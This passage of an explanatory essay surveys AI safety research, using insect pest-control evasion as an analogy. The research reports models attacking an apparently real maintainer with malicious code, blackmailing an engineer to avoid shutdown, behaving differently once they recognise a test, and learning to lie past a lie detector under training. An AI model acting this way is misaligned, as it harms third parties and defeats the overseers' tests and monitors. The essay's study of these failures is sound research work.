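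In its reasoning, the model called the people it was targeting "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked because it believed this, evidence that the maintainer was real should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by replaying the incident without internet access. They restarted the model just before it submitted the malicious code, and edited the summary of its earlier work to include up to 16 direct or indirect statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise.

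With all 16 statements in place, Mythos 5 continued the attack in all 25 runs, so information about the victim made no visible difference. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued the attack in only 3 of 25. In separate questioning, the model usually answered that the attack would harm a real person once about four of the statements were present.

Mythos 5 does not fit the comparison with choosy females well, because it attacked even when the evidence pointed clearly to a real target. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of motivated reasoning, in which the model tends to reach conclusions that let it continue its task. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in models' answers about the maintainer, and all 15 supported the view that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as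 a sign of a staged project, although human developers commonly keep such files.

They also suggest that the model's safety training may have carried over better to answering questions than to long, difficult tasks. That would be more like the hot spot around Okinawa's oil storage base, which few sterile males reached, than like evolved avoidance.

Five other models showed the same gap between answers and actions, though its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked whether the maintainer was real, instead of whether the attack would harm a real person, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5. The replays were simulations, so a model that called the maintainer simulated could have been right for the wrong reasons.

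### Newer models that recognise the test

The comparison fits Anthropic's newer models better. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the task. They also read the models' reasoning to find out why the other runs stopped short:

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason for stopping short |
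|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

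The possibility of an alignment test came up in Mythos 5's reasoning in only 2 percent of runs. It came up much more often with Anthropic's later models, which attacked far less. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell whether these models had become safer or better at recognising this kind of test. The program staff on Okinawa would have had the same difficulty telling whether females had become choosier or the sterile males had become worse.

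GPT-5.5's perfect score is also less reassuring than it looks, because the model may not have got far enough in the new challenges to face the same choice. It frequently continued the attack in the replay of the original incident, which started with the attack already well advanced.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. In 89 percent of runs, GPT-6 Astra wrote in its reasoning that the results of its actions were fabricated, yet it still tried to deliver malicious code in about a third of all runs. A model that concludes nobody can be hurt may take risks in a test that it would not take in real use, so tests can overstate the danger as well as understate it. Developers cannot assume that the two errors cancel out.

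### When telling the difference pays

Training favours distinguishing artificial scenarios from real use only if the unwanted behaviour is rewarded elsewhere. This could happen when developers train models on ordinary tasks, because a grader may miss an improper shortcut and reward it. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that this kind of training favours models whose reasoning justifies whatever completes the task, although they call their evidence relatively indirect.

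Suppose safety scenarios make up 10 percent of training and reward only proper behaviour. On the remaining 90 percent, a model earns 1 on average if it takes improper shortcuts and 0.8 if it doesn't:

| Behaviour | Reward on safety scenarios | Reward on ordinary tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proper everywhere | 1 | 0.8 | 0.82 |
| Shortcuts everywhere | 0 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Shortcuts only on ordinary tasks | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |

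Behaviour that depends on telling safety scenarios from ordinary tasks scores highest, and the model does not need to tell them apart very accurately. If it mistook one in five of each for the other, it would still average 0.94.

Releasing more sterile males increases the advantage of choosy females, whereas adding more safety scenarios reduces the advantage of a model that sometimes misjudges them, because each mistake lowers its reward. With the error rates above, behaving properly everywhere earns more reward once safety scenarios exceed about 44 percent of training. If the grader stopped rewarding shortcuts, the model would lose this advantage at any percentage.

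It is not known how often training rewards unwanted behaviour in this way. Outside researchers rarely have the details of a company's training, and Järviniemi and colleagues say they did not have those details for the models they tested.

### Penalising what a lie detector flags

Cundy and Gleave studied a training method that directly rewards evasion. They used a dataset of about 65,000 examples, each pairing a truthful and a deceptive answer to the same question. They trained a lie detector, a simple classifier that read a model's internal activity, on 5 percent of the examples. They then used it to help label the rest and trained the model on those. A truthful answer scored 1, a lie that the detector caught scored −1, and a lie that it missed scored 2. These scores represent the preferences of reviewers who favor a pleasing lie unless something warns them.

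If the detector catches a share t of all lies, the average lie earns

2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t

Honesty earns a reward of 1, so indiscriminate lying earns less on average than honesty once the detector catches more than a third of lies. When it catches 70 percent, the average lie earns −0.1. One might expect a detector that good to make the model honest.

Cundy and Gleave trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small model, against a lie detector using GRPO, an algorithm that lets the model experiment with different answers and scores them against one another. When the detector caught less than about 70 percent of lies, the trained model lied in more than 85 percent of its answers. Some lies were harder to detect than others, and training reinforced the ones the detector missed. How easily the detector caught the average lie mattered little, just as the average female's choosiness matters little to selection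 if a few females are much choosier than the rest.

Cundy and Gleave also used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from a fixed set of answer pairs. A model trained this way does not try out answers of its own, so it has fewer chances to find lies that work. Deception stayed below 25 percent at realistic detection rates. Three of their trained models illustrate the range:

| Training algorithm | Lies the detector caught | Deceptive answers after training |
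|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

Under GRPO, the model was mostly honest with a good detector and overwhelmingly deceptive with a somewhat worse one. Bull and Gomulkiewicz's simulations had a similarly sharp threshold.

A developer could easily choose a detector setting that misses too many lies. When Cundy and Gleave set the detector to raise a false alarm on 1 percent of truthful answers, it caught about 91 percent of lies. At 0.1 percent, it caught only about 68 percent. The lower setting saves reviewers 90 false alarms per 10,000 truthful answers, but it may produce a model that lies most of the time.

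A third influence was a penalty for drifting from an honest starting model. With a detector that caught about 68 percent of lies, deception fell towards zero as the researchers strengthened the penalty, and reached about 90 percent when they made it weak. The penalty made much less difference when the detector was good. The penalty works somewhat like the immigrant flies that dilute an evolving preference.

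These results come from one dataset and simulated reviewers, and the model had already been trained for honesty. Larger models might do better or worse. Cundy and Gleave note that detectors become more accurate as models grow, but they also expect larger models to need fewer successful lies to learn from. They doubt that such a strong penalty for drift is practical for companies' most advanced models. Earlier researchers who trained a model against a monitor of its written reasoning also saw the reasoning change in ways that avoided triggering the monitor.

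All four conditions for avoidance can be present when a model is trained against a lie detector, but the closest parallel is insecticide resistance, because a lie that the detector misses is rewarded regardless of what happens to other lies. Continuing to train against a weak detector therefore makes the problem worse, whereas continuing an adequate release of sterile males ends it.

Some protection remains after training. In the GRPO run with the weaker detector, the detector still scored many lies as more suspicious than truthful answers, but below the threshold. Cundy and Gleave recommend keeping a separate monitor that has no part in training, so that training does not directly select for answers that escape it.

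### Removing material before training

A developer can also keep a model from learning something. O'Brien and colleagues wanted models that lacked knowledge useful for biological weapons, so they compiled a list of technical terms from relevant papers. Their strictest filter removed every training document that contained two or more of these terms, which was 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training phase and 9.4 percent in the final one. A less strict version sent suspect documents from the final phase to a classifier and kept those it labeled harmless.

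Researchers trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on questions about the removed subjects but showed no loss of other abilities. The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by retraining these models on biothreat-related text. The models resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (words and word fragments). Earlier safeguards, which developers add after the main training, usually fail within several hundred steps.

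Filtering training data leaves a model nothing to evade. The model is never trained on the removed text, so it cannot learn to respond to that text differently, and it produces no answers drawing on it that training could reinforce. Removing wild host plants on Yonaguni worked in a similar way against *Bactrocera latifrons*, because a female without fruit for her eggs is no better off choosing a different mate.

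The method can still fail if other people restore the information it removed. The retraining used 300 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 550 billion in the original training, and someone with more text and patience might succeed. The filtered models could also use dangerous information when a user or a search tool supplied it. Adding a safeguard after training helped with that problem, but none of the defences that O'Brien and colleagues tested withstood retraining combined with supplied information. These failures are closer to the reinvasions of Kume than to resistance, because the removed information comes back from outside.

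Screening is also imperfect, because a document can discuss a dangerous subject while using fewer than two of the listed terms, and stricter rules discard more harmless science. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because O'Brien and colleagues trained even the unfiltered model only until it answered half of the four-option questions correctly, and guessing would get a quarter right. A more capable model might work out some of the missing knowledge from the documents that remained.

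Filtering suits knowledge that appears mostly in recognisable documents. Removing everything a model could learn deception from would be much harder, since novels, news reports and court records all describe it. For the same reason, filtering could remove descriptions of particular tests but could not easily remove a model's general ability to recognise tests.

### Teaching reasons and character

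Kutasov and colleagues wanted to change how a model behaves in situations its training never covered. In earlier tests, Claude and other models faced fictional dilemmas and sometimes did something seriously wrong, such as blackmailing an engineer to prevent their shutdown. The researchers compared several ways of correcting this in Claude Sonnet 4. The model had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the tests, so its pretraining data could not have included accounts of them.

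The most direct way was to train the model on similar dilemmas in which an AI resists temptation. The table gives the average rate of misbehaviour across three test scenarios, involving blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime:

| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Resisting similar temptations | 30 million | 15% |
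| The same, with ethical reasoning in the answers | about 30 million | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advising users about their own dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

In the last row, the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice, so the training looks quite different from the test. This training matched the result of the best direct training with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The result depended heavily on the quality of the answers, and misbehaviour rose to 19 percent when the researchers left out a step in which Claude rewrote its advice to follow Anthropic's constitution, a statement of how Claude should act and why.

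More importantly, training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits outside the three scenarios. The model trained to give advice did best in these audits overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had been trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved far more often in unfamiliar situations than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

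This is strong evidence that a good result on an artificial scenario can be misleading even without deception. Kutasov and colleagues call direct training risky because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect but doesn't reduce it much in general. The trap ratios on Okinawa had a similar weakness, since they could have stayed high while females were rejecting the sterile males.

The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AIs behaving well. In one experiment this reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent, even though the stories were not about blackmail. The benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

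The order of training may explain part of this. Teaching principles first should favour behaviour that works everywhere over behaviour that depends on a cue. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) found that two models could adopt different values after identical training on examples, depending on which documents they had been trained on beforehand.

Behaviour learned through character training can still depend on a cue. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in a test scenario had a name other than Claude. Even after studying the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what they thought than when asked what Claude would think, and the difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. Some of the good behaviour seems to belong to a character that the model does not always adopt.

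Anthropic has used these techniques in every model it has released since Opus 4.5, which presumably includes Mythos 5. If so, they did not prevent the attack during AISI's test. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic looked for similar failures in simulations with models from six developers and still found some. Kutasov and colleagues do not claim that their methods would stop a model from learning to cheat if its other training rewarded cheating.

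Teaching reasons therefore makes a model less dependent on the details of its training scenarios, but training still rewards the model for distinguishing those scenarios from other tasks. The audits are also artificial, so a model might recognise them as tests. Training on advice and stories probably gives a model less reason to treat tests as special than training on thousands of staged temptations does, though Kutasov and colleagues did not measure this.

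### The methods against the four conditions

Training against a weak lie detector comes closest to meeting every condition, and Cundy and Gleave observed avoidance spreading during such training. There is good evidence that models can recognise artificial scenarios, but much weaker evidence that training rewards them for exploiting this ability.

| Method | Is there a cue to exploit? | Do responses vary? | Does avoidance earn reward? | Is there time for it to spread? |
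|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial scenarios | Yes, models often recognise tests | Yes, between models and between runs | Only if other training rewards the unwanted behaviour | Probably, in long training |
| Lie detector | Yes, some lies look honest to the detector | Yes, especially when the model tries out its own answers | Yes, a missed lie earns twice as much as the truth | Yes, seen with GRPO and weak detectors |
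| Filtering | No, the model never meets the material | No, if the filter is thorough | No | No, but outsiders can restore the knowledge |
| Reasons and character | Sometimes, such as the AI's name | Yes, less after good training | Not from this training alone | Depends on the training that follows |
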